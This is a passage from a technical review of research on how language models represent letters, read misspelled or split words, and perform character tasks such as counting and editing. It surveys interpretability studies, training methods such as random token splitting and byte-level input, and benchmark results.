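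*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) avoided this problem by wrapping passages from *Pride and Prejudice* to widths between 30 and 80 characters. In Gemma 3 4B, the positions formed a smooth spiral only from about layer 18 of 34, much later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yet the dimensions that contain the position had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the positions formed a compressed line. The curve's shape therefore doesn't reliably show where a model uses its count.

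They also found that seven of the eight clearest position features at layer 20 each responded to almost the same positions as a single MLP neuron. This makes it less likely that such features are products of the method used to find them. It also suggests that MLPs carry more of the position signal in this model's later layers than one would expect from the attention-based account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's early layers. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, so their study is not a fully independent check. Neither they nor T-Tech traced the heads that add up token lengths and compare the total with the line width. Of these models, researchers have described those steps in detail only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

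## Reading misspelled words

A model can break lines correctly using only the length of each token, but to read a misspelled word it has to identify the word from tokens that normally stand for something else. "Young" is a single token in many vocabularies, but a stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Both tokens appear often in training text, but neither has anything to do with being young. The input no longer contains the token ID for "young" or its embedding.

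### Separating the typo from the split

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the neurons and attention heads that deal with misspelled words. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). For each model they kept only the definitions it answered correctly with high confidence, so accuracy without typos was 100% by design. They then found the tokens that mattered most for the answer and inserted a random letter or digit into them, as in "a youneg s5wan".

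With one typo per definition, accuracy ranged from 69% in the smallest Llama model to 96% in the largest Qwen model. However, a right answer doesn't prove the model repaired the misspelled word, because "a swan" alone might suggest "cygnet". Tsuji and colleagues did not test definitions with the misspelled word left out, which would have shown how often the remaining words are enough.

A typo introduces a wrong letter and also breaks the word into more tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a third version of each definition, which has the correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one:

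| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Clean | a · young · swan |
| Misspelled | a · you · neg · swan |
| Split | a · y · oung · swan |

They averaged each MLP neuron's activation over the tokens of the affected word and the answer position, and calculated a score:

score = average on misspelled text − the higher of the averages on clean and split text

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on misspelled text and 0.2 on clean text. If it averages 0.8 on split text, it mostly responds to broken-up words, and its score is only 0.1. If it averages 0.3 on split text, its score is 0.6. Tsuji and colleagues call the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

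A neuron can still score highly without helping to repair typos. For example, one that responds to digits inside words would do so because of strings like "s5wan". Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish components that fix typos from components that typos disrupt.

### Where the typo neurons are

In Gemma 2, many typo neurons are in the first fifth of the layers and few are in the last fifth. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the last fifth instead. All three families also have many in the middle 60% of the layers, but most neurons would fall there even if they were spread evenly.

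Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers fix typos using nearby tokens, while the middle layers use the wider context. They base this on earlier work about what layers at different depths generally do. Their experiments don't test the suggestion, because they did not vary the amount of context. The late neurons in Llama and Qwen might also have a simpler explanation. Late layers prepare the next-token prediction, and an odd fragment such as "neg" changes what is likely to follow.

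For Gemma 2, the researchers compared 100 definitions that the model answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. When the answer was right, more of the typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. When it was wrong, more were in the earliest layers in the two larger Gemma models. Some of the early neurons that make Gemma stand out may therefore be signs of damage.

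### Removing the typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues set the typo neurons to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Misspelled, intact model | Misspelled, typo neurons off | Misspelled, random neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off | Clean, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 73% | 87% | 84% | 98% |
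| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 91% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 46% | 61% | 73% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 80% | 93% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92% | 71% | 91% | 84% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 85% | 96% | 93% | 99% |

In Gemma 2 2B, removing the typo neurons lowered performance by 13 percentage points on misspelled text and 16 on clean text. Performance fell more on clean text in six of the ten models. Only three models, all Qwen, lost more on misspelled text, by 4 or 5 points. So the models need these neurons for the task in general, not specifically for typos. Tsuji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that the neurons also process general features of grammar or word structure.

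The evidence that models need typo neurons to read misspelled words is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the typo neurons because they were active, but many of the random neurons used for comparison are probably close to zero anyway, so switching those off changes little. A fairer test would compare the typo neurons with equally active neurons in the same layers.

### Heads that spread their attention

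To find "typo heads", Tsuji and colleagues measured how unevenly each head spread its attention over the available tokens. They applied the same subtraction as for neurons, but selected the 1.5% of heads with scores furthest from zero. A positive score means that the head concentrates more on particular tokens when there is a typo, and a negative score is meant to show that it spreads its attention more widely. The strongest negative scores were about ten times as large as the strongest positive ones, so the researchers conclude that heads fix typos by drawing on the context broadly.

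The control for splitting works less well for negative scores. If a head's attention measures 0.6 on clean text and 0.5 on both split and misspelled text, it responds the same way to a typo and a harmless split, but its score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Some typo heads may therefore respond to any broken-up word. Tsuji and colleagues also judged that one head in Gemma 2 9B, which recognises sentence boundaries, was disrupted by typos and did not help to fix them. Most typo heads attended strongly to the special token at the start of the text, which fits poorly with the idea that they gather information from the whole context.

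Removing heads gave erratic results:

| Model | Clean, typo heads off | Clean, random heads off | Misspelled, typo heads off | Misspelled, random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 81% | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 35% | 67% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 46% | 97% | 41% | 88% |

In Gemma 2 27B, removing random heads did far more damage than removing typo heads, while in Qwen 2.5 3B the reverse was true. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and a random selection can by chance include a head that the model needs for almost everything. Determining whether the typo heads matter more than others would require averaging over many random selections. Accuracy on clean text fell by at least as much as accuracy on misspelled text in every model in the table, so there is no sign of heads that work only on typos.

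### How models join the pieces of a word

If the components that handle typos also matter for correct text, they may belong to a more general process that joins tokens into words. Models need this process because rare words have no token of their own. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied it, mainly in Llama 2 7B, in *From Tokens to Words*. They took words that are normally a single token, split them at random points ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the vector at the last piece with every token embedding. By layer 15 of 32, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time.

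When the test was repeated with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters or by deleting or inserting one, the best rate fell to about 40%. The rate rose and fell at about the same depths as before, so the model seems to use a similar process for correctly spelled and misspelled words. The process is much less reliable when the pieces don't spell the word.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers information from a word's earlier tokens and that MLPs then retrieve the whole word from an "inner lexicon". In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers and very little after that. To test the role of the MLPs, they split country names into pieces and asked the model for the capital. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74% when they removed the same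 number of random MLP outputs.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports another sign of this process in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The researchers trained linear probes to predict the current token and the ones before it from the vector at a single position. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of words like this, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word. After this replacement, the letters of the pieces may also be harder to read from the last token's vector, though the earlier positions still have their own vectors.

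### Patching one word into another

Both studies from 2024 relied largely on reading vectors. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate the process more precisely, again starting with Llama 2 7B. They measured success as the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the same word as a single token, near the end of the network. Similarity varied widely with the split, reaching 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

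"Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so any difference at that piece must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the attention heads in layer 1 (the second layer) from "poor" to "error", the final vector moved towards "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap on average, and three heads together accounted for 39%. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last.

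The attention output mattered about eight times less in ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", so its effect is fairly specific to joining pieces of a word. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, though the number of layers involved varied. These stages come closer to a dedicated circuit than anything Tsuji and colleagues found, but the circuit is for joining tokens, and Busigin and Pinter tested it only on correctly spelled words.

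They also argue that the MLP does not retrieve stored words, because multiplying its output by different amounts changed the result smoothly. This is weak evidence, since the multiplication happens after the MLP has produced its output. Multiplying a retrieved vector could change the result just as smoothly.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text in which every letter was its own token. The original words still became readable inside the models. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers made fewer words readable, and removing the readable words from early layers onwards lowered accuracy on questions. However, the number of readable words doesn't explain how much accuracy a model loses when text is split into letters, since Qwen2.5-7B had the fewest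 but lost much less accuracy than Llama-3.2-3B.

This tolerance of unusual splits probably has more than one source in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) traces it to instruction tuning, but Llama 2 7B joins split words without instruction tuning. Perhaps ordinary training teaches models to join split words, and instruction tuning makes them more likely to answer sensibly when a question contains an unfamiliar split.

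### One head in the first layer

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, includes the "Subword Merge Head", which joins the pieces of a word, among the known types of attention head. A small course project on an online forum examined one such head in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. When asked what "comptuer" means, the model described a computer. With the head set to zero, the model answered that the word means to be part of something.

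The author then removed each head in turn while the model corrected words whose first two letters had been swapped. Only removing this head had a large effect. Its removal made no noticeable difference on text without typos, but such text may contain few words that need joining. The author tested one small model, used one type of typo in the main experiment, and included only words that the intact model could correct. The author also points out that backup heads might have hidden the role of other heads.

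This head has some independent support. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, gave three Llama models long words with scrambled inner letters, such as "relatinioshp", and measured how much attention the last piece of each word paid to the word's own pieces. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, heads 2 and 3 in the first layer stood out at every level of scrambling, and head 3 is the one the forum project had singled out.

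Wei and colleagues describe such heads as specialised for word form, but they did not remove any of them. Their measure also sums attention across all the pieces of a word, so it can rise simply because scrambling breaks the word into more pieces. Tsuji and colleagues used split text to control for this, but Wei and colleagues had no equivalent control.

### Letters, fragments or context

A model could repair a misspelled word by using information about the letters in each token, recognising a familiar token or sequence of tokens, or inferring the word from the rest of the sentence.

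Context seems to matter little at the misspelled word. Wei and colleagues replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores and measured the similarity between the scrambled word's vector and the original's. Removing the context hardly changed this similarity, even when all the inner letters were scrambled. The amount of scrambling mattered much more, as the final similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled and about 0.5 when all of them were. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found only slightly lower rates when they left out the text before a split word.

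These measurements stop at the last piece of the word, before the model has processed the text that follows. Context can still help later. Garg and Beck (*Spontaneous Context Restoration*, 2026) replaced vectors from damaged prompts with vectors from clean ones in five pretrained models. The replacements had the largest effect at the damaged words in early layers, then at the undamaged words in later layers, and finally at the answer position. This is compatible with context making up for a damaged word, but information would move towards the answer position in any prompt.

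Garg and Beck also trained small transformers on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models often continued a sequence correctly even when some of its numbers were wrong. Tolerance of errors can therefore be a side effect of training that involves no letters, at least when the rest of the input determines the answer.

It is harder to tell whether a model relies on a word's letters or on familiar tokens. An example from Busigin and Pinter suggests that the tokens themselves matter. Llama 2 7B handles "advanced" well when it is split into "ad" and "vanced" but badly when it is split into "advance" and "d". In the second case it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it takes the "d" as the start of a new word ("draft" or "diet"). Both splits contain the same letters in the same order, so the difference must come from what the model has learned about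 the particular tokens.

Models may also recognise some common misspellings from their training text. A model could learn that the tokens of "comptuer" mean "computer", for example, without knowing any of the letters. This can't explain how models read randomly scrambled words, since few of those strings are likely to occur in the training data. But a lightly scrambled long word usually keeps a recognisable piece, such as "relat" at the start, which narrows down the possibilities.

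One result hints that the joining head may pass on some information about spelling. In the forum project, when the logit lens was applied to the head's output, the top tokens often began with the last letter of the previous piece. However, this evidence comes from looking through examples by hand.

A direct test would compare scrambled letters with replaced ones. "Relatinioshp" contains all the letters of "relationship", but a version with unrelated letters in the same places would not. If both versions break into equally unfamiliar pieces and the model recognises the scrambled one more often, it must be using the letters. Wei and colleagues only scrambled letters, so their results can't show whether the model does this. Another test would edit the letter information in a piece's embedding, as MW and JB did for first letters in GPT-J, and check whether the model then reads the misspelling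 as a different word.

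## Training models to represent characters

Language models rarely need exact spellings to predict ordinary text. If that is why they do badly on character tasks, training that rewards letter knowledge should help, and might even produce the specialised heads that Datta and colleagues failed to find for letter counting. However, a lack of reward may not be the only problem, because the model would still receive tokens instead of individual letters.

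### Learning character tasks from scratch

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained small transformers only on text-editing tasks. Twelve of the 19 tasks involve characters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence, reversing its letters or capitalising every third one. The other seven are similar edits to whole words. None of the tasks is to count how often a letter occurs.

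The researchers used an artificial vocabulary of single characters and between 256 and 32,768 random strings, all of the same length (4, 6 or 8 characters). Each sentence consisted of 16 of these strings. Editing a string usually produces one that isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into single characters. If "kTqa" is one token, for example, its reversal is the four tokens "a", "q", "T" and "k". The model has to learn from many such examples which characters each token contains.

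Accuracy on the character tasks stayed near zero for a long time, then rose steeply. The rise came later with larger vocabularies or longer tokens. Word tasks showed a much weaker effect. For four-character tokens, the table gives the training step at which accuracy on the character tasks passed 0.5%, the paper's threshold for emergence. The last column is for models with an extra module that reads characters.

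| Vocabulary | Parameters | Tokens only | With character module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The suddenness may partly come from the scoring, because an answer counted only if every character was right. Reversing 16 four-character tokens means writing 64 characters, not counting spaces. If each is right with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

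accuracy = (probability of a correct character)^64

A model that gets 95% of characters right would score about 4%, and one that gets 99% right would score 53%. Steady learning could therefore look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring affects the curves, but they cite earlier work in which less strict measures changed at the same points. The scoring can't easily explain why the rise came so much later with larger vocabularies, because the answers were the same length.

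The model without the module did not learn the character tasks at all when trained on Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers. Training required these abilities from the first step, so a lack of reward can't be the whole reason for the delay.

### Explaining the delay

Cosma and colleagues argue that text contains very little information about the letters in a token, because people seldom mention something so obvious to a reader. They compare spelling to commonsense facts, which writers also leave out. Their measure is mutual information:

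information = average of log [p(context, spelling) ÷ (p(context) × p(spelling))]

If a word's context revealed nothing about its spelling, the joint probability would equal the product of the two separate probabilities, so the fraction would be 1 and the information would be zero. They argue that the information is close to zero for ordinary tokenized text, but it can't be exactly zero, since Sato and Sasano found that merge rules, spelling patterns and word endings all make a token's context somewhat informative about its letters. The artificial vocabulary has almost none of these cues, so it probably makes letters harder to learn than real text of the same size would.

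Cosma and colleagues predict the length of the delay before a model starts to generalise using a theory from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), which explains sudden learning in transformers trained on a formal language. The theory can be pictured as a diagram with tokens on one side and characters on the other, where the model adds a link each time it learns that a token contains a character. At first the links form small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of links, most of the clusters join into one, and according to the theory this is when the model starts to generalise. Cosma and colleagues put the critical number at √(V × k), where V is the vocabulary size and k is the number of characters per token. When they divided the training steps by this quantity, the curves for different vocabulary sizes rose at about the same place.

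The table allows a rough check of the percolation theory, under which doubling the vocabulary should delay emergence by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The measured factors are 1.44 for the model with 45 million parameters and 1.36 for the one with 150 million. If the model had to see each token a fixed number of times, the factor would be 2, because each token would appear half as often. The percolation theory fits better, but other processes could also produce a delay that grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, and the researchers did not look for the links inside the models.

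The character module is a one-layer transformer with about 1 million parameters. It reads the characters of each token, and the main model can attend to the results. With the module, the smallest model learned the tasks about as quickly as a model with 15 times as many parameters did without it. In the paper's table, doubling the vocabulary still delays emergence in two of the three model sizes, from 77,000 to 110,000 steps in one and from 20,000 to 45,000 in the other, although the paper says the module makes emergence effectively independent of vocabulary size.

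### Adding spelling to the embeddings

In 2021, Itzhak and Levy tested a simpler way to supply letters. Before training a RoBERTa-Large model on text, they trained its embeddings so that a probe could spell each token from them. A new probe then spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens correctly, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary RoBERTa-Large. They then trained the whole model on Wikipedia for 24 hours, or about 16,000 steps, and did the same with an otherwise identical model that started from random embeddings. After the first 1,000 steps, the two models' losses (their prediction errors) on unseen text never differed by more than 0.01.

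Itzhak and Levy suggest that a model can quickly learn what it needs to know about characters from the tokens alone. Another possibility is that training overwrote the spelling information, since it was only used to set starting values. The paper reports neither a probe of the embeddings after training nor a test of the model on spelling tasks. The result shows that starting with spelling information helps little with predicting text, but leaves open whether it would help with counting letters.

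Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, made the spelling a permanent part of the input:

embedding = ½ × (learned token vector + scaled sum of letter vectors)

The method rotates each letter's vector by an amount that depends on the letter's place in the token, then adds up the vectors. Without the rotation, "tar" and "rat" would have the same sum. The letters here are actually bytes, the units in which computers store text, and an unaccented letter takes one byte.

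In models with 44 to 816 million parameters, the change saved about 8% of the computation needed to reach a given loss. For the largest model, the loss fell from 2.912 to 2.897. Without the rotation, it fell to 2.899, so letter order contributed little. A benefit almost as large as the full 0.015 improvement might not be visible in the near-identical curves from Itzhak and Levy's experiment, although the two losses measure different kinds of prediction.

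The effect on character tasks was larger. With three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% on letter counting and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position. Neither model reversed any word correctly, and both usually wrote the word forwards. Rabe and colleagues don't report how well a model would do on their counting test by always giving the most common count. Even so, 27.4% is low for a model that receives the letters of every token, so later layers evidently don't learn to count letters just because the embedding contains them.

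### Giving each letter its own place

In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose where in the model to represent each letter. Their method, interchange intervention training, uses activation patching to train the model. The researchers know what the output should be after each patch, and they train the model until it produces that output.

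Suppose the task is to reverse a string, and "abc" and "def" are each one token. A simple program would store the three letters of "abc" in three variables and output them in reverse order, as "cba". If someone replaced the third variable with the first variable from "def", the program would output "dba". Training aims to make the network respond to the same replacement in the same way.

The researchers used T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model. After its first layer, each token has a vector of 512 values. They divided the first 256 into 16 slots of 16 values, one slot for each letter of the token, and left the other 256 for everything else. In one example, the task was to reverse a string. They ran the model on "def" and saved the values in its first slot, which should come to represent "d". They then ran it on "abc", replaced the values in the third slot with the saved ones, and adjusted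 the model's weights to make "dba" more likely. They mixed these examples with ordinary ones, such as "abc" with the answer "cba". Because letters can move between slots, "d" must have the same code in every position.

They trained separate models for six tasks. These are the results for four of them, with and without the interventions:

| Task | Familiar tokens, without | Familiar tokens, with | New tokens, without | New tokens, with |
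|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 49% | 60% | 0.3% | 28% |
| Converting units by moving the decimal point | 87% | 95% | 65% | 68% |
| Unscrambling a word | 98% | 99% | 3% | 73% |
| Correcting a misspelled word | 69% | 77% | 63% | 64% |

The other two tasks depend more on context. One is correcting typos such as "actuall", which could stand for "actual" or "actually". The interventions raised accuracy on these from 37% to 47%. The other is finding a word that matches a definition and is hidden backwards in a string of letters. Accuracy rose from 24% to 61% when the hidden word involved new tokens, but by less than one percentage point on the hardest version. ByT5, a larger model that reads bytes, reversed 99% of strings correctly but did worse than the intervention model on context-dependent typos.

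The model has no way of knowing how an unfamiliar token is spelled, so Huang and colleagues supplied the letters themselves. They averaged the slot values for each letter over 2,000 training examples, then wrote these averages into the slots of familiar tokens to spell out the new string. The large gains on new tokens therefore show that the later layers use the slots, since inserting letters there often produced the right answer, but not that the model had learned to spell new tokens. Inserting letters worked only 28% of the time for reversal, so the slots' control over the output is far from complete, at least on that task.

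The slot values also formed a separate cluster for each letter, with the vowels near one another. The same part of an ordinary T5 model had no such clusters. Training took 2.5 times as long with this method, but the finished model was no slower. Huang and colleagues evaluated the models only on character tasks, so the effect on their other abilities is unknown.

### Splitting tokens at random

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) changed only how the tokenizer split the training text. Kaushal and Mahowald had tested the idea that varied splits of the same word help a model learn its letters, but only on simple word vectors. *StochasTok* applies this idea to transformers.

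The algorithm first tokenizes the text as usual. It then picks a token at random and, if two other tokens in the vocabulary join to form it, replaces it with that pair, choosing at random if there are several pairs. It repeats this for a set fraction of the text's length, usually one tenth, so a text of 1,000 tokens gets 100 attempts. "Hug" might become "h" and "ug", or "hu" and "g", and a later step could split "ug" again.

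Because all the pieces are already in the vocabulary, researchers can switch the splitting on or off at any stage of training. BPE-dropout, an older method, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges and can produce tokens outside the model's vocabulary.

Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them all with normal tokenization on multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words has the most n's, ends in "ad" or is the longest. The model first trained on randomly split tokens soon reached almost perfect accuracy. The model first trained with normal tokenization did not reach high accuracy, and BPE-dropout helped only partly. Random splitting did not lower scores on general language benchmarks. They found a similar advantage in a model with 275 million parameters and on adding numbers of up to three digits.

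Random splits can help an existing model too. After 30,000 steps of normal training, about 2,000 more with random splits were enough for the 50-million-parameter model to learn the word questions almost perfectly. The same amount of extra training with normal tokens did not have this effect. Random splits also helped GPT-2.

The study drew its training and test questions from the same 1,000 common words and held none out. Fine-tuning could therefore have taught the model the letters of those particular words, and the earlier random splits could have only made them easier to learn. The model did generalise to questions about strings of lengths outside the range in its fine-tuning data.

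Sims and colleagues also compared the vectors for different splits of the same word. These vectors moved closer together with each layer in the StochasTok model but not in the ordinary model. The StochasTok model had evidently become better at recognising a word however the tokenizer split it. This resembles the joining process that Kaplan and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B, but it is only indirect evidence of letter knowledge, because a model could map "h" and "ug" to the same vector as "hug" without making the letters easier to read from that vector. Sims and colleagues did not use letter probes or examine individual heads in this analysis.

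### Reading bytes

A byte-level model receives every letter, so it doesn't have to learn how tokens are spelled. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte-level model. The conversion used less than 1% as much data as a typical initial training run. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches that roughly match Olmo's original tokens. Olmo's transformer then processes one vector per patch, and another small network turns the results back into bytes.

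The researchers compared Bolmo with Olmo and earlier byte-level models on CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling words and inserting, deleting or swapping letters, and on EXECUTE, which extends the idea to other languages:

| Model | Reads | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 7B | Bytes | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Subword tokens | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| TFree-Hat 7B | Bytes | 54.2% | 41.6% |
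| BLT 7B | Bytes | 52.3% | 46.3% |
| EvaByte 6.5B | Bytes | 50.8% | 43.8% |

All three earlier byte-level models did worse than Olmo, so direct access to letters is not enough. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that training on more text made up for Olmo's lack of it. Bolmo's training data also included 75 million tokens of exercises modelled on the CUTE test but not taken from it. These exercises can't explain all of Bolmo's advantage, because it still did better than a version of Olmo trained further on the same data.

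Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo, although larger patches can make it faster. It averaged 48.9% on mathematics, compared with 55.3% for Olmo, but scored slightly higher on code. The researchers attribute most of the decline in its scores to the extra training in general rather than to the use of bytes.

Bolmo's large transformer still receives one vector per patch, not one per letter, so the first small network has to encode the patch's letters in that vector in a form the transformer can use.

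### Whether a dedicated circuit results

These methods differ in how much they reveal about the model's internals:

| Change | Character tasks | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling in the initial embeddings | Not tested | Spelling readable at the start, not checked afterwards |
| Spelling in every embedding | Better at counting and position, not at reversal | Letters present by design, their later use not traced |
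| Training on character tasks alone | Learned late, or not at all in the smallest models | Not examined |
| Interchange intervention training | Better, by very different amounts | Letter slots that affect the output |
| Random splits | Much better after fine-tuning | Different splits of a word converge |
| Byte input | Much better in Bolmo, not in earlier models | Letters present by design, their later use not traced |

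Subword tokens make letters harder to learn, but they don't put a fixed limit on what a model can do. Interchange intervention training and random splits both improved performance on character tasks without changing the model's architecture or vocabulary. In that sense, much of the weakness in ordinary models is a side effect of how they are trained, since predicting text rewards letter knowledge only slightly and the usual tokenization gives a model few chances to learn it.

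None of these studies has shown that such training produces a dedicated circuit. The letter slots in T5 come closest because they are small, have a known location and work the same way for many tokens. But they only store letters. Huang and colleagues did not identify the heads that read the slots, and they did not erase the slots to test whether the model needs them. The model might keep a second copy of the letters in the other half of the vector, or it might also use the slots for other information.

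Higher scores alone can't settle the matter, just as they couldn't for Garcia's update to the attention weights.

The models from Sims and colleagues would be good ones to search for a dedicated character circuit. They come in pairs that differ only in how the tokenizer split their training text. After the same fine-tuning, the model trained on random splits answers letter questions almost perfectly, while the other does not. Researchers could patch each attention head between questions that differ in a single letter, then remove the most important heads and test the model on ordinary language tasks. If a few heads mattered only for letters, the random splits would have produced a dedicated circuit. If the effects of patching were spread across many heads even in the model that answers correctly, that would be good evidence of a diffuse mechanism.

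## Reliability on spelling, counting and other exact text tasks

Most people use models that read subword tokens. Their reliability on exact text tasks depends on the task and on whether they answer immediately, reason in writing first, or use a tool such as a code interpreter.

### Models that answer at once

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 and asked for the final number without any other text, so the models were not meant to spell a word out first. These are the results for five of them:

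| Model | How often a letter occurs | Number of different letters | First position of a letter | Last position of a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81% | 45% | 54% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 57% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 43% | 34% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 31% | 21% | 16% |

Letter counting looks like the easiest task in CharBench, where even Mistral 7B scored 72%. Datta and colleagues got about 33% from base models of similar size, probably because they used each right answer equally often, while Uzan and Pinter describe balancing only string length in CharBench. A letter usually occurs once in a word, so a model that often answers "1" would do well on CharBench. This would explain how Mistral 7B beat Llama 3.3 70B at counting despite being the weakest model on the other three tasks. Mistral's accuracy also fell more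 steeply than any other model's as the true count rose. But a shared habit of answering "1" can't explain all the errors, because different models mostly failed on different words.

On the two position tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy depended most on the length of the token that contained the letter. The model found the letter's position within the token less often as token length increased.

CharBench doesn't ask models to change a word. CUTE (2024) did, and it found that models could spell words but often failed to edit them. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, compared edits to letters with the same edits to whole words. A typical letter task is to add a "b" after every "e" in "there". The prompts contained four worked examples, after which the models answered directly. Llama 3.3 70B spelled 99.5% of English words correctly, but did much worse at changing them:

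| Operation | Letters in an English word | Words in an English sentence | Letters in an enciphered word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether it is there | 76% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Insert | 14% | 97% | 99% |
| Delete | 68% | 97% | 99% |
| Replace | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| Swap | 13% | 91% | 98% |

The last column is for English text in which each Latin letter was replaced with an Amharic one. Tokenizers split most Amharic letters into several tokens, so no letter is part of a longer token. Llama can evidently carry out all these operations, but it fails when applying them to letters inside familiar tokens.

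However, when Edman and colleagues kept the Latin alphabet but made each letter visible by forcing Llama to read English one byte at a time, the model inserted letters correctly only 21% of the time. They suggest that its knowledge of English interferes, because it tends to write real words even when the correct answer is not one. The unusual input also led to random capitals, extra spaces and endless repetition, so some of these failures have little to do with letters.

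### Newer models with and without written reasoning

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including several released in 2026. Some of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and for two of them the researchers compared results with this mode on and off. No model used tools. Half of the test items were English and half consisted of random letters. The table shows the results with four examples in the prompt:

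| Task | Qwen3.6-27B, at once | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | Gemma 4 31B, at once | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a string | 98.0% | 100% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| Whether it contains a given letter | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Longest of several strings | 97.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Whether it is a palindrome | 95.2% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
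| Edit distance between two strings | 32.8% | 29.8% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 89.0% |
| Text between two character positions | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.8% |

None of these tasks tests letter counting, so the high scores in the first row don't mean that the models can count the r's in "strawberry". The test also didn't include the leading proprietary models of 2026, so the low scores may not apply to them.

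Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The standard method fills in a table comparing every prefix of one string with every prefix of the other, with 11 × 11 = 121 entries for two ten-letter words. A model that answers immediately can't write down any of these entries. GPT-OSS-20B, which ran only with reasoning, was right 89% of the time, but reasoning barely helped Gemma and did not help Qwen.

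Qwen recognised 91% of true palindromes without reasoning but only 77% with it. Larni and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds variation that disrupts a task the model already does well. The examples in the prompt may also have contributed, since they go straight to the answer and could have led Qwen to reason less carefully. With reasoning on, it scored 95.5% without any examples, 81.9% with one and 88.6% with four. Gemma's scores with and without reasoning are so similar that it may have written very little reasoning on most of these tasks.

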